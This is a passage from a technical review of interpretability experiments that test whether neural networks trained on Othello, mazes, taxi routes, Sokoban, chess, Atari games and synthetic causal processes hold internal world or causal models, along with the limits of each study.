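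With the right encoding, a linear probe reaches 99% accuracy. Part of the board is easy to guess from the moves because an occupied square stays occupied. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore used a board on which discs are never flipped as its baseline. The probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the activations contain the results of the flips, not just which squares are occupied.

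The finding is easy to reproduce. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board with a linear probe even in a single-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

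To test whether the network uses this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed its activations until their probe decoded a different one. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the actual one. Nanda and colleagues made such edits just by adding a vector to the activations. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reported near-perfect success with targeted edits of this kind.

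Some of these edits create boards unlike any in training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates one that adds a disc to an empty square. An Othello game starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so after 20 moves there are always 24. The edited board has 25, which no game of that length can produce, yet the network's predictions change to fit it.

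This is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of state. It isn't evidence about robustness to shifts, because the tests of legal play used the same random games and rules as training. The choice of training games also matters. An Othello network trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games after researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

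### One board or many local rules?

The board is a state, and the mechanism is whatever updates it after each move. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering only a small part of it. For example, they found a neuron that fires after a particular flanking move and flips the opponent's discs in the network's representation. They couldn't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm, but they thought it more likely that it has only the rules.

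One reader replied that a collection of local rules might be close to the best this architecture can do. Applying a few general rules in many places is not obviously more efficient for the network than storing the full conditions for a legal move separately for each square.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The paper's method summarises each neuron as a set of conditions on the board. Neurons that check whether a move flanks the opponent's discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

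So the two sides of the dispute are partly talking about different things. The network can have a single internal board, which researchers can read and edit as a whole, and still maintain it with hundreds of small rules. Local rules also aren't evidence against a causal model, since a causal Bayesian network is a collection of local rules, one for each variable.

Othello has one flipping rule for the entire board. If the network stores a separate version of it for each group of squares, editing one version leaves the others unchanged. In this respect, the network would resemble agent B, with its list of separate switch points, more than agent A.

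Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules by training linear probes that distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and separate three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to flank, and moving out of turn. The probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low but rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations shift from one turn to the next and looks for a change at the suspected move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the detector ranks the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, or 75% after a further transformation of the activations. But a move's legality is a consequence of the rules in one position, and a network could represent it without storing the rules in any editable form. They left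 causal tests to future work.

### Networks that learned two sets of rules

Changing the rules is a more direct way to study mechanisms. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same size on mixtures of two games, with 20 million examples of each. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. The networks scored above 0.98 at predicting moves in every game, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible prediction.

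Each network trained on a mixture of two games largely uses one representation of the board for both. Chawla and colleagues edited the board in a variant of Othello using directions from probes trained on the standard game, and this steered the network's predictions nearly as well as using directions from the variant's own probes. In another test, the two games differed only in the names of their squares. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way.

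Chawla and colleagues found a circuit in the network's middle layers that represents which game is being played. The most relevant result is that steering this circuit changed which rules the network applied to an opening that is legal in both games but leads to a different board in each. A matched control had no such effect. This resembles the test proposed for the doctor network, in which researchers look for where a shift label acts on a mechanism.

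The resemblance is limited because these networks get no label and must infer the game from the moves, so the shift is unknown to them. They also saw both sets of rules millions of times in training. A network that switches between two complete sets of rules would pass this test just as well as one that can change only the flipping rule. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to describe a third game to a network and see whether it could play.

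### Mazes that arrive as a list of connections

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with about 19 million parameters to write out the shortest path through a maze. The input lists every pair of connected cells, with a semicolon after each pair, followed by the start and the target. The two networks they studied, Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. To encode positions in the text, Stan uses a separate learned code for each position, while Terry uses rotary embedding.

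In both networks, attention heads in the first layer copy the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it. Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Terry has a single feature for each connection, while Stan combines a feature for the specific connection with a general one that appears at every semicolon. This combination may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed.

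Spies and colleagues switched connections on in 200 examples and off in another 200, and checked whether the path changed accordingly. Switching a connection on generally worked better than switching one off. In the network called Stan, switching one on worked in 35% of cases, while switching one off always failed. The examples for switching off had one more connection than any maze in Stan's training data, and Stan couldn't solve such mazes even without this change.

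Stan could sometimes handle an extra connection if it appeared only in the activations, so its limit seems to come partly from how it processes long inputs and not only from how it finds paths. The training mazes also contained no loops. Adding a connection to a maze where every cell is already reachable creates a loop, so a network that takes the new short cut has solved a kind of maze that was not in its training data.

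The maze solvers resemble the policy oracle more closely than any other network here. A connection determines whether a step succeeds, so it is part of the environment's mechanism. The network receives a list of exactly which connections are open, much as the doctor receives a label describing what has happened to the ward. Good performance across many mazes therefore means low average regret across many known changes.

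But the list also gives the maze solver the whole map, whereas the doctor has to know what curing X does to Y. By Li and colleagues' standard, the solver's map isn't "learned", because an equally simple function could read each connection from the input.

### A street map that nobody gave the network

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines a 48-layer network trained on taxi rides that follow random walks through Manhattan. The network receives the origin, the destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. It has to learn the map from these rides. Other researchers had already tested its behaviour and concluded that the map it had learned was incoherent.

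Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in the activations for each of 4,516 intersections. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then "teleported" the taxi by replacing its encoded position with that of an intersection next to the goal. They used a lenient criterion, counting an intersection as a success if the network's next turn reached the goal from the new position in at least one ride. Of the intersections they could test, 99.3% met this criterion.

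They also tested the streets, which are closer to a mechanism because they determine where each turn leads. They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most, which is a suitable way to test for a stored mechanism. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

The network also has a "compass" that encodes the direction of the goal. With the compass removed, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. When Beckmann and colleagues fixed the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees.

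Unusually, we know how this network performs outside its training conditions. In training, rides started 9 moves from the goal. When the median distance to the goal was 32 moves, the network made an illegal turn in 8.5% of rides. In another test, the researchers replaced its choice three quarters of the time with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, and it made an illegal turn in 25.6% of rides.

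Beckmann and colleagues traced these failures to overlap between the directions for different intersections. When a ride is long and far from its goal, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and noise can make a wrong intersection more active than the true one. The mistake is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. In one group of harmful mistakes, removing the noise cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80%, and strengthening the true signal cut it by 56%.

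By Theorem 3, an accurate causal model is enough to compute good policies, but a network can have a fairly accurate map and still use it badly. Failure under a shift is therefore weak evidence that a network has no model. The tests also left the streets unchanged, so they don't show whether the network could find another route after being told that a street was closed.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

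Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from 250 million moves. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the next state. It is a recurrent network that runs through its three layers three times before each move.

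Bush and colleagues trained small linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. Together, their predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they improve when the agent has to stand still, which gives it extra time to compute.

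Bush and colleagues tested the edits on levels they designed with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route, and they also added a vector pointing towards the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path in the third layer succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. For the path of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The weakest result was for box paths in the first layer, where the edits succeeded 56.2% of the time and random vectors 31.5%.

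The agent therefore has a plan and follows it. But the rules of Sokoban don't determine which of two valid routes an agent should prefer, so editing the plan tests what the agent intends rather than what it expects a push to do. Bush and colleagues show individual examples of the agent planning in unfamiliar levels, including some where walls appear and disappear, but they don't measure its performance across a set of such changes.

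### The circuit that builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out in detail how an agent of the same design builds its plans. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers per square, which gives 96 "channels", each a map of the board. They labelled 59 of these as path channels, where a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move off it in a certain direction. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 points, while erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3.

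Editing these channels also controlled the agent better than editing along the directions that probes found. Edits to the box channels produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe-based edits. For the agent channels, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network extends its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. If the plan is to push a box right from one square, a kernel extends the plan to the square where the box would land. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and cancel it. Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernels "part of a learned transition model". This design makes the agent use the same rule everywhere, whereas Othello networks may need a separate rule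 for each part of the board.

This is the clearest mechanism in any of these experiments, and Taufeeque and colleagues also edited it by multiplying the kernels by 1.4. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after the edit it solved one 40 × 40 level, because stronger kernels could sustain longer paths.

It doesn't yet test whether the kernels contain the agent's beliefs about pushing. One could test that by altering the kernel for "right" so that it spreads the plan downwards, then checking whether the agent plans as if boxes pushed to the right move down.

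The same circuit also shows why a mechanism in the network may not match the one in the environment. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in the game, but the path channels don't record a route's total penalty. The agent tends to take shorter routes because they connect a box to its target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. Someone who inferred from its usual choices that it was counting steps would have predicted the wrong route.

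### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a search program with a neural network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The version they used takes only the current board as input and returns a probability for each legal move. It has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes them easy to locate.

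Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles in which the best move depends on what follows. They replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered puzzle. Replacing them on the square where the network's own next move would land, after the opponent's reply, did about as much damage as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Replacing them on most other squares did much less. A probe could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line of play.

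These edits show that the network uses information about a future move, but they work by causing damage. An interchange intervention would go further by inserting a different future move and checking whether the network then chose the first move that prepares for it. The experiment also did not change how any piece moves, so it provides evidence about a plan but little about the rules behind it.

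Later work shows that such a plan doesn't always determine the decision. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then drop. It concluded that look-ahead still operates on these puzzles but learned habits override it. Someone who observed only the network's moves might think it never found the solution.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports look-ahead in a very different kind of network, an image generator trained to draw the best move on a picture of a chessboard. Probes on its activations predicted the opponent's reply and the follow-up move better than probes given the board and the correct first move. Probes could already read both moves at the first step of drawing. The paper does not edit the activations, so it does not show that the generator uses this information.

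### Learned simulators of Atari games

IRIS and DIAMOND are world models in the reinforcement learning sense, networks that learn to predict the next frames of a video game. IRIS turns each image into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, whereas DIAMOND generates the image directly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed both on the Atari games Breakout and Pong and took the true values from the game's memory.

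Probes are scored here by R², the share of a variable's variation that they explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. The best linear probes for Breakout gave:

| Variable | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
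| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score equally well from the image, so they are not evidence of learning. The ball is better evidence, but before IRIS makes any predictions, the component that turns images into symbols already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The transformer raises this only to 0.85.

Zhang also edited IRIS while it simulated Breakout, by pushing its activations along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed its predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang concluded that the network uses these representations, but this is too strong, because a larger push in almost any direction will tend to change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

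The effects were also small. The largest push along a ball direction changed the predictions by 0.002 on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, while deleting the most important of the 16 symbols changed them by more than 1. The measure gives only the size of the change, so it can't show whether shifting the ball further left in IRIS's internal representation makes IRIS predict a bounce off the left wall.

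There is independent evidence that IRIS doesn't always keep its world consistent. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), who built DIAMOND, trained DIAMOND and IRIS on the same recordings and found visual inconsistencies between consecutive frames only in IRIS.

Zhang examined only the simulator, not the agent that plays the game. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) explains that the agent learns by practising inside the simulator. Even a perfect simulator would therefore neither support nor undermine the theorems' claim about agents.

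### What the experiments leave untested

According to the theorems, if an agent has low regret across known shifts or goals, its choices determine a model of its environment. None of these experiments recovered such a model from switch points and then looked for it inside the network.

The 2024 theorems also might not apply to most of these games, because their rules involve no chance. The theorems hold for "almost all" environments, which may exclude those whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

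| Experiment | Shifts measured first? | What it found | Did edits follow the true rules? | Premise left untested | Conclusion left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues) | No | State | Yes, even on a board no game could produce | Any change of rules | Whether the flipping rule is one editable mechanism |
| Two-game Othello (Chawla and colleagues) | In part: two sets of rules, both from training | State, and a signal for which rules apply | Yes, for the board and the choice of rules | Labelled shifts and new rules | What the network stores for each rule |
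| Mazes (Spies and colleagues) | In part: mazes with more connections | Mechanism, copied from the input | Often when adding connections, less often when removing them | Worst-case regret | Whether the network learns mechanisms it isn't told |
| Taxi rides (Beckmann and colleagues) | Yes, and the network made more errors | State, a goal direction and part of a mechanism | Mostly, including on unusually long rides | Changes to the streets | Whether editing a street changes the route |
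| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | No, only examples | Plan | Yes, in specially designed levels | Regret under changed walls or rules | Any mechanism behind the plan |
| Sokoban circuit (Taufeeque and colleagues) | No | Plan and part of a mechanism | Yes for moves; one larger level after strengthening the kernels | Regret under changed walls or rules | Whether altered kernels change what the agent expects |
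| Chess (Jenner and colleagues) | No | Plan | Unknown: the edits only caused damage | Any change of rules | How the network represents the rules |
| Atari simulators (Zhang) | No | State | Unknown: only the size of the change | Any shift, and the agent's regret | Mechanisms, and anything inside the agent |

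## Experiments on networks trained on artificial processes of known structure

Games have known rules, but most involve no chance, and researchers can't add a little noise to a game like Othello to see how it affects the network. Researchers who write the data-generating process themselves can add chance and vary one property while holding the rest fixed. They choose every variable, link and probability, so they can compare what they extract from a network with the true process. They can also calculate how well an ideal predictor would do and compare the network with it to get the network's exact regret on that process.

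These experiments may extract only a dependence between inputs, meaning that one input helps to predict another. They may instead extract a belief about a hidden state, or a mechanism that would still give the right answers after someone intervened on its causes. Most of them find a dependence or a belief.

### Hidden Markov processes and belief states

A hidden Markov process moves at random between unobserved states and emits a visible symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. Its three hidden states are the positions in this cycle. Someone who starts reading partway through has to work out the position from the symbols.

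A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows the process, assigns to the hidden states. Write the current belief as a row of probabilities η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ hold the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the repeating process this gives:

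| Symbols seen so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 33% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |

An observer who has seen "0, 1" and one who has seen "1, 0" make the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for the symbol after that. The first observer is certain it will be a 0, while the second gives a 75% probability to a 1. A belief state can therefore contain more information than is needed to forecast the next symbol.

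Each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about a different state. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to forecast the next symbol would reproduce the arrangement of these points in its activations. They tested this on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales, which a network is unlikely to reproduce by accident. They ran every possible input through the trained network, recorded the 64 activations after its last layer, and fitted a linear map from them to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely matched the fractal.

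The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the linear map didn't create the fractal.

Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same forecast for the next symbol. The last layer alone didn't contain the full arrangement of belief states, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol forecasts. The network had thus kept distinctions that didn't affect its next forecast, though it could discard them by the last layer, where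 only that forecast matters.

This is good evidence that the network has a belief about the state. The correct beliefs depend on the transition probabilities, so the network must encode those probabilities in some form. But a linear map to beliefs can't show what form they take, or whether changing one of them would change the network's later beliefs as the formula requires.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

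*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests whether a network's activations fall into discrete states that behave like those of the process it was trained on. The figures here come from a revision, which replaced the design and main results of the version posted in May 2026.

His process has four hidden states and six symbols. The transition probabilities are the same in all three conditions, "easy", "medium" and "hard", which differ in how clearly the symbols indicate the state. One state, for example, emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy condition, 45% in medium and 24% in hard. He trained five two-layer transformers in each condition, and all 15 came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the ideal predictor's validation loss (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits).

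The method has four steps:

1. Run a set of calibration sequences through the network and sort the activations into four groups with K-means, a standard clustering method.
2. Match each group to the hidden state it fits best, using the true states, and then freeze the groups.
3. Label the activations on new sequences with these groups, count how often each group follows each other group, and compare the resulting table with the true transition probabilities.
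4. Replace activations and check whether the network's forecasts change as the hidden states imply.

The score for the transition table is its average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true one, a measure that is 0 when two distributions match:

| Labels come from | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
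| Trained network, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy condition, the trained network's groups recovered the transitions far better than random labels, but so did the groups from a network that had learned nothing. Training helped only in the medium condition, where it helped in all five runs. In the hard condition, no network did better than chance. Results showed the same decline from easy to hard with a second set of transition probabilities.

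The untrained network succeeds because the transition counts come from data that the true process generated. Any labels that follow the hidden state will reproduce its transitions, even if the network has no information about what tends to follow what. An untrained transformer scrambles recent symbols without erasing them, and in the easy condition those symbols nearly determine the state. Step 3 therefore tests whether the activations track the state, but it can't show that the network stores the transition probabilities.

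The groups also track the state imperfectly. In the easy condition, knowing the previous label made the next one more predictable by 0.104 nats, whereas the transition table implies a gain of about 0.32 nats for the true hidden states. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the network has to infer the state before it receives the symbol that state emits. The ideal observer's best guess is right only 56% of the time, compared with 49% for the groups.

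Abdullah X also fitted linear probes to the correct beliefs, much as Shai and colleagues had done. The probes explained 93%, 85% and 78% of the variation in the three conditions. But probes on the untrained network did about as well, and probes given just the last four symbols did as well or better. So for this process, the fact that a linear probe can recover the beliefs is not evidence of learning. The Mess3 result is stronger evidence of learning because the linear map's error fell during training.

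The interventions tested whether the network uses the groups. In one, he replaced an activation with one from a different sequence. In the easy condition, the forecast changed by 0.009 when both activations belonged to the same group and by 0.236 when they didn't. The figures were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium condition, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard condition. Part of this gap is expected whatever the groups mean, because K-means puts similar activations in the same group, and swapping similar activations should change the output less.

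The other intervention, "state forcing", is more informative. It replaces an activation with the average for one group and compares the network's forecast with the symbols that the matching hidden state emits. In the medium condition, the correct group's average reduced the KL divergence from 0.385 to 0.188, while a wrong group's average gave 0.394. In the hard condition, the right and wrong averages did about equally well (0.0223 and 0.0228).

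State forcing tests the link from a state to the symbol it emits at the same position. Testing a transition would require forcing a state at one position and checking the forecast at the next. The edited activations also seem to come from the final layer, which does not feed into later positions, so the edit probably couldn't have affected later forecasts. The medium condition therefore provides evidence that a network has learned to track the state and uses it, but not that it contains an editable transition mechanism.

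Abdullah X doesn't claim that the networks contain discrete states. He cites Elia Torre and colleagues (2025), who found that recurrent networks can imitate the jumps of a hidden Markov process with continuously varying activity. A belief is also continuous, so forcing it into four groups loses information, especially when the symbols leave the observer unsure. Failure in the hard condition therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks a good model of the process, and its forecasts were nearly ideal there too.

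### Reading a graph from gradients

A causal graph over several measured variables is closer to what the 2024 theorems recover. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to predict the next values of many variables from their recent past, then inferred a graph from how sensitive the predictions were to each input.

Suppose a sensor's reading today is 0.9 times the lawn's moisture yesterday, plus noise. If a network has learned this relationship perfectly, raising yesterday's moisture by a small amount raises the predicted reading by 0.9 times that amount. Changing yesterday's reading doesn't affect the prediction, because it adds no information once yesterday's moisture is known. So there is an arrow from moisture to reading and none from the reading to itself.

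In general, let xⱼ be the value of some variable at some earlier time. The theorem states that xⱼ is a direct cause of Xᵢ exactly when

Hⱼ = E[ (∂ log p(Xᵢ | past) / ∂xⱼ)² ] > 0.

This quantity is the average squared sensitivity of the whole forecast distribution to xⱼ. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ², it equals the prediction's average squared slope in xⱼ, divided by σ². With σ = 1, the sensor example gives 0.9² = 0.81 for moisture and 0 for the earlier reading.

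Observation alone is enough here because causes come before effects and the data record the order. Without that record, it could not settle the direction of the arrow between fire and smoke. The theorem assumes that no variable affects another within the same time step, that the network's window reaches far enough back to include every direct cause, and that no effects cancel exactly. It also assumes that hidden influences create no link between a variable and its non-causes once the direct causes are known. The proof requires continuous inputs, so it wouldn't cover the doctor's yes-or-no diseases.

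The method depends most on its assumption about hidden influences. Suppose two sensors measure the moisture of the same lawn, and nobody records the moisture itself. Each sensor's past readings help predict the other's, because both carry information about the lawn. A good predictor is sensitive to both, so the method draws arrows between the sensors. The network has learned a dependence that is real in the data but fails under intervention, since pouring water over one sensor does not affect the other.

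The experiments support this. Wang and colleagues simulated systems of 10 to 50 variables, with about three direct causes for each variable and up to a million observations. They estimated the sensitivities with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back to its inputs using modified gradients, and kept the k highest-scoring inputs for each variable. The transformers generally matched or beat standard causal discovery methods, especially on nonlinear systems with plenty of data. The transformers produced more false arrows as the number of hidden variables grew, but passing the graph to a method designed for hidden variables removed much of the error.

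Choosing k also requires some knowledge of the answer. When the network had learned the structure well, a k far from the true average of three could change the score considerably.

Wang and colleagues also changed each input by one standard deviation and measured the effect on the network's predictions. These effects correlated strongly with the gradient scores, which confirms that the gradients describe the network accurately. But this test changed the network's inputs and not the process, so the two measures would agree even on a false arrow between the sensors.

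The theorem applies to any model that fits the true forecast distribution well enough, so the title overstates the transformer's role. A simple convolutional network often performed about as well. On a benchmark based on air-quality, traffic and medical records, a small two-layer network beat a simplified transformer on two of the three datasets, with AUROC scores of 0.91 against 0.87 for air quality and 0.87 against 0.72 for the medical data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

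### Comparing TabPFN's attention with true graphs

TabPFN is a network that receives a whole table of data and predicts one column for new rows, without further training. Its developers trained it on artificial tables generated by structural causal models. Since each table can come from a different process, TabPFN can't rely on memorising one graph. It might instead have learned to infer something about the graph from the table.

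*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to turn the frozen network's activations into a graph and found that the causal information was concentrated in the middle layers. As with any flexible probe, the decoder might have done some of the causal discovery itself.

Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler probe in the supplement to their medical study, *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*. They generated 300 linear and 300 nonlinear causal models with 5 to 12 variables each. They gave TabPFN v2 a table of 150 training rows and 50 test rows from each model, and compared its attention between columns with the true graph. TabPFN v2 has 12 layers with six attention heads each.

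For links between input columns, no single head had an AUROC much above the chance level of 0.5. A logistic regression that combined all six heads reached about 0.60 to 0.68. In the classification task, it scored 0.683 in the first layer and 0.602 in the last. A weak trace of which columns are related explains these scores better than the idea that TabPFN works out how its inputs affect one another, because we would then expect the score to rise in later layers.

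Attention from the column being predicted gave a much clearer result. In the classification version, its AUROC for identifying that column's direct causes was near or below chance in the first four layers, then rose to 0.89 by the sixth layer and 0.94 by the eleventh. The regression version reached 0.98. In the last layer, a direct cause received an average attention of 0.276, compared with 0.076 for both indirect causes and unrelated columns.

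This result doesn't show that TabPFN identifies causes, because the test can't distinguish them from useful predictors. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues always chose the last variable in the causal order as the target, so none of the inputs was an effect of it. The direct causes are then exactly the columns that help predict the target when all the others are known. If the target were a disease and the table included its symptoms, a good predictor would attend to the symptoms as well as the causes. Placing the target in the middle of the graph would show whether TabPFN treats causes and effects differently.

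Even for true causes, attention doesn't show how a cause affects the target. Causes that raise the target received about the same attention as causes that lower it (0.282 and 0.272). TabPFN also combines two columns into each unit that attention acts on, so the attention weights alone can't separate the two columns.

Li, Al Jorf and colleagues then changed TabPFN's attention. They generated another 144 causal models, trained TabPFN on unshifted data, and tested it after an intervention on a variable that doesn't affect the target. Directing the target's attention towards its true causes raised the AUROC of the predictions by 0.011 on average when they tuned the strength of the change on a different kind of shift. Using a random graph instead produced no such gain. So the attention affects the predictions, and the intervention had made TabPFN's usual predictions somewhat worse than they needed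 to be. Directing attention towards the true causes would have helped little if TabPFN had already relied only on them.

The same change had almost no effect on the next version, TabPFN v2.5. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) also tried to steer v2.5 by adding directions to its activations, but found that these directions didn't transfer to new samples. It attributes this to TabPFN making each prediction relative to the other rows in the table. If so, researchers may not find a fixed direction for a mechanism in this kind of network, because the network has to infer the mechanism from each table.

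### From predictors to agents

A forecast can be treated as a decision because it earns a score, and its regret can be measured against an ideal predictor. By this measure, the networks trained on hidden Markov processes were excellent agents. But each was trained on only one process, and the theorems require low regret across many. The theorems therefore don't imply that these networks have a causal model, so the lack of evidence for one doesn't count against the theorems.

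One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the setting of known shifts. They joined stretches of data from systems with different graphs, and found that the transformer needed less data when it also received a number identifying the current system. This number works like a shift label. However, the network had trained on every labelled system, so it could have learned each graph separately, just as the two-game Othello networks could have stored two complete sets of rules.

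The belief-state result only partly carries over to agents. Training rewards a predictor for getting every probability right, but the fire dispatcher needs to know only whether the chance of fire exceeds one in six. Chances of 39% and 90% call for the same action, so she may never learn to distinguish them. An agent that does well under every mixture of shifts needs finer distinctions, because each mixture changes the point at which two actions are equally good. Belief states should therefore be easier to find in robust agents than in agents trained for one fixed task, though none of these experiments tests this.

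Beliefs matter most for agents that aren't told which shift has occurred. Researchers could use the methods of Shai and colleagues to search such an agent's activations for the probability that, say, the smoke machine is running.

Reading a graph from gradients is riskier when the data include an agent's own actions, because the unrecorded reasons for those actions are hidden common causes. In the city that sends engines mostly to the worst fires, the method may draw an arrow from engines to damage.

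Attention like TabPFN's also doesn't reliably show what an agent has learned about causes, because a predictor can use symptoms as readily as causes. A doctor choosing a treatment has to distinguish the two, since soothing a rash doesn't cure measles.

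## Why more than one extracted model can fit the same agent

Two different extracted models can both fit everything an agent does and everything researchers measure inside it. They may attribute different goals and different beliefs to the agent, describe different algorithms running in the same network, or divide the world into different variables.

### Goals can offset beliefs

The fire dispatcher weighs the loss from leaving a fire unattended against the cost of a wasted trip. If p is the chance of fire, L is the loss and a wasted trip costs 1, she sends an engine when pL > 1 − p, which is the same as

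L · p/(1 − p) > 1.

The dispatcher's decision depends only on the loss multiplied by the odds of fire. She thinks fires break out in 10% of cases, which is odds of 1 to 9, and puts the loss at 5. Suppose a colleague thinks they break out in 25% of cases, or odds of 1 to 3, but puts the loss at 1.67. His odds are three times as high and his loss is a third as large, so the two make the same decision. Hearing the alarm multiplies both dispatchers' odds by 5.8, so they still agree. They also agree when someone runs the smoke machine, rewires the alarm or masks it, because none of these shifts changes how often fires start.

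The same construction works with any number of states. If an agent gives state s a probability p(s) and gets utility u(d, s) from decision d in that state, then a second agent with nonzero probabilities p′(s) and utilities u(d, s) · p(s)/p′(s) has exactly the same expected utility for every decision.

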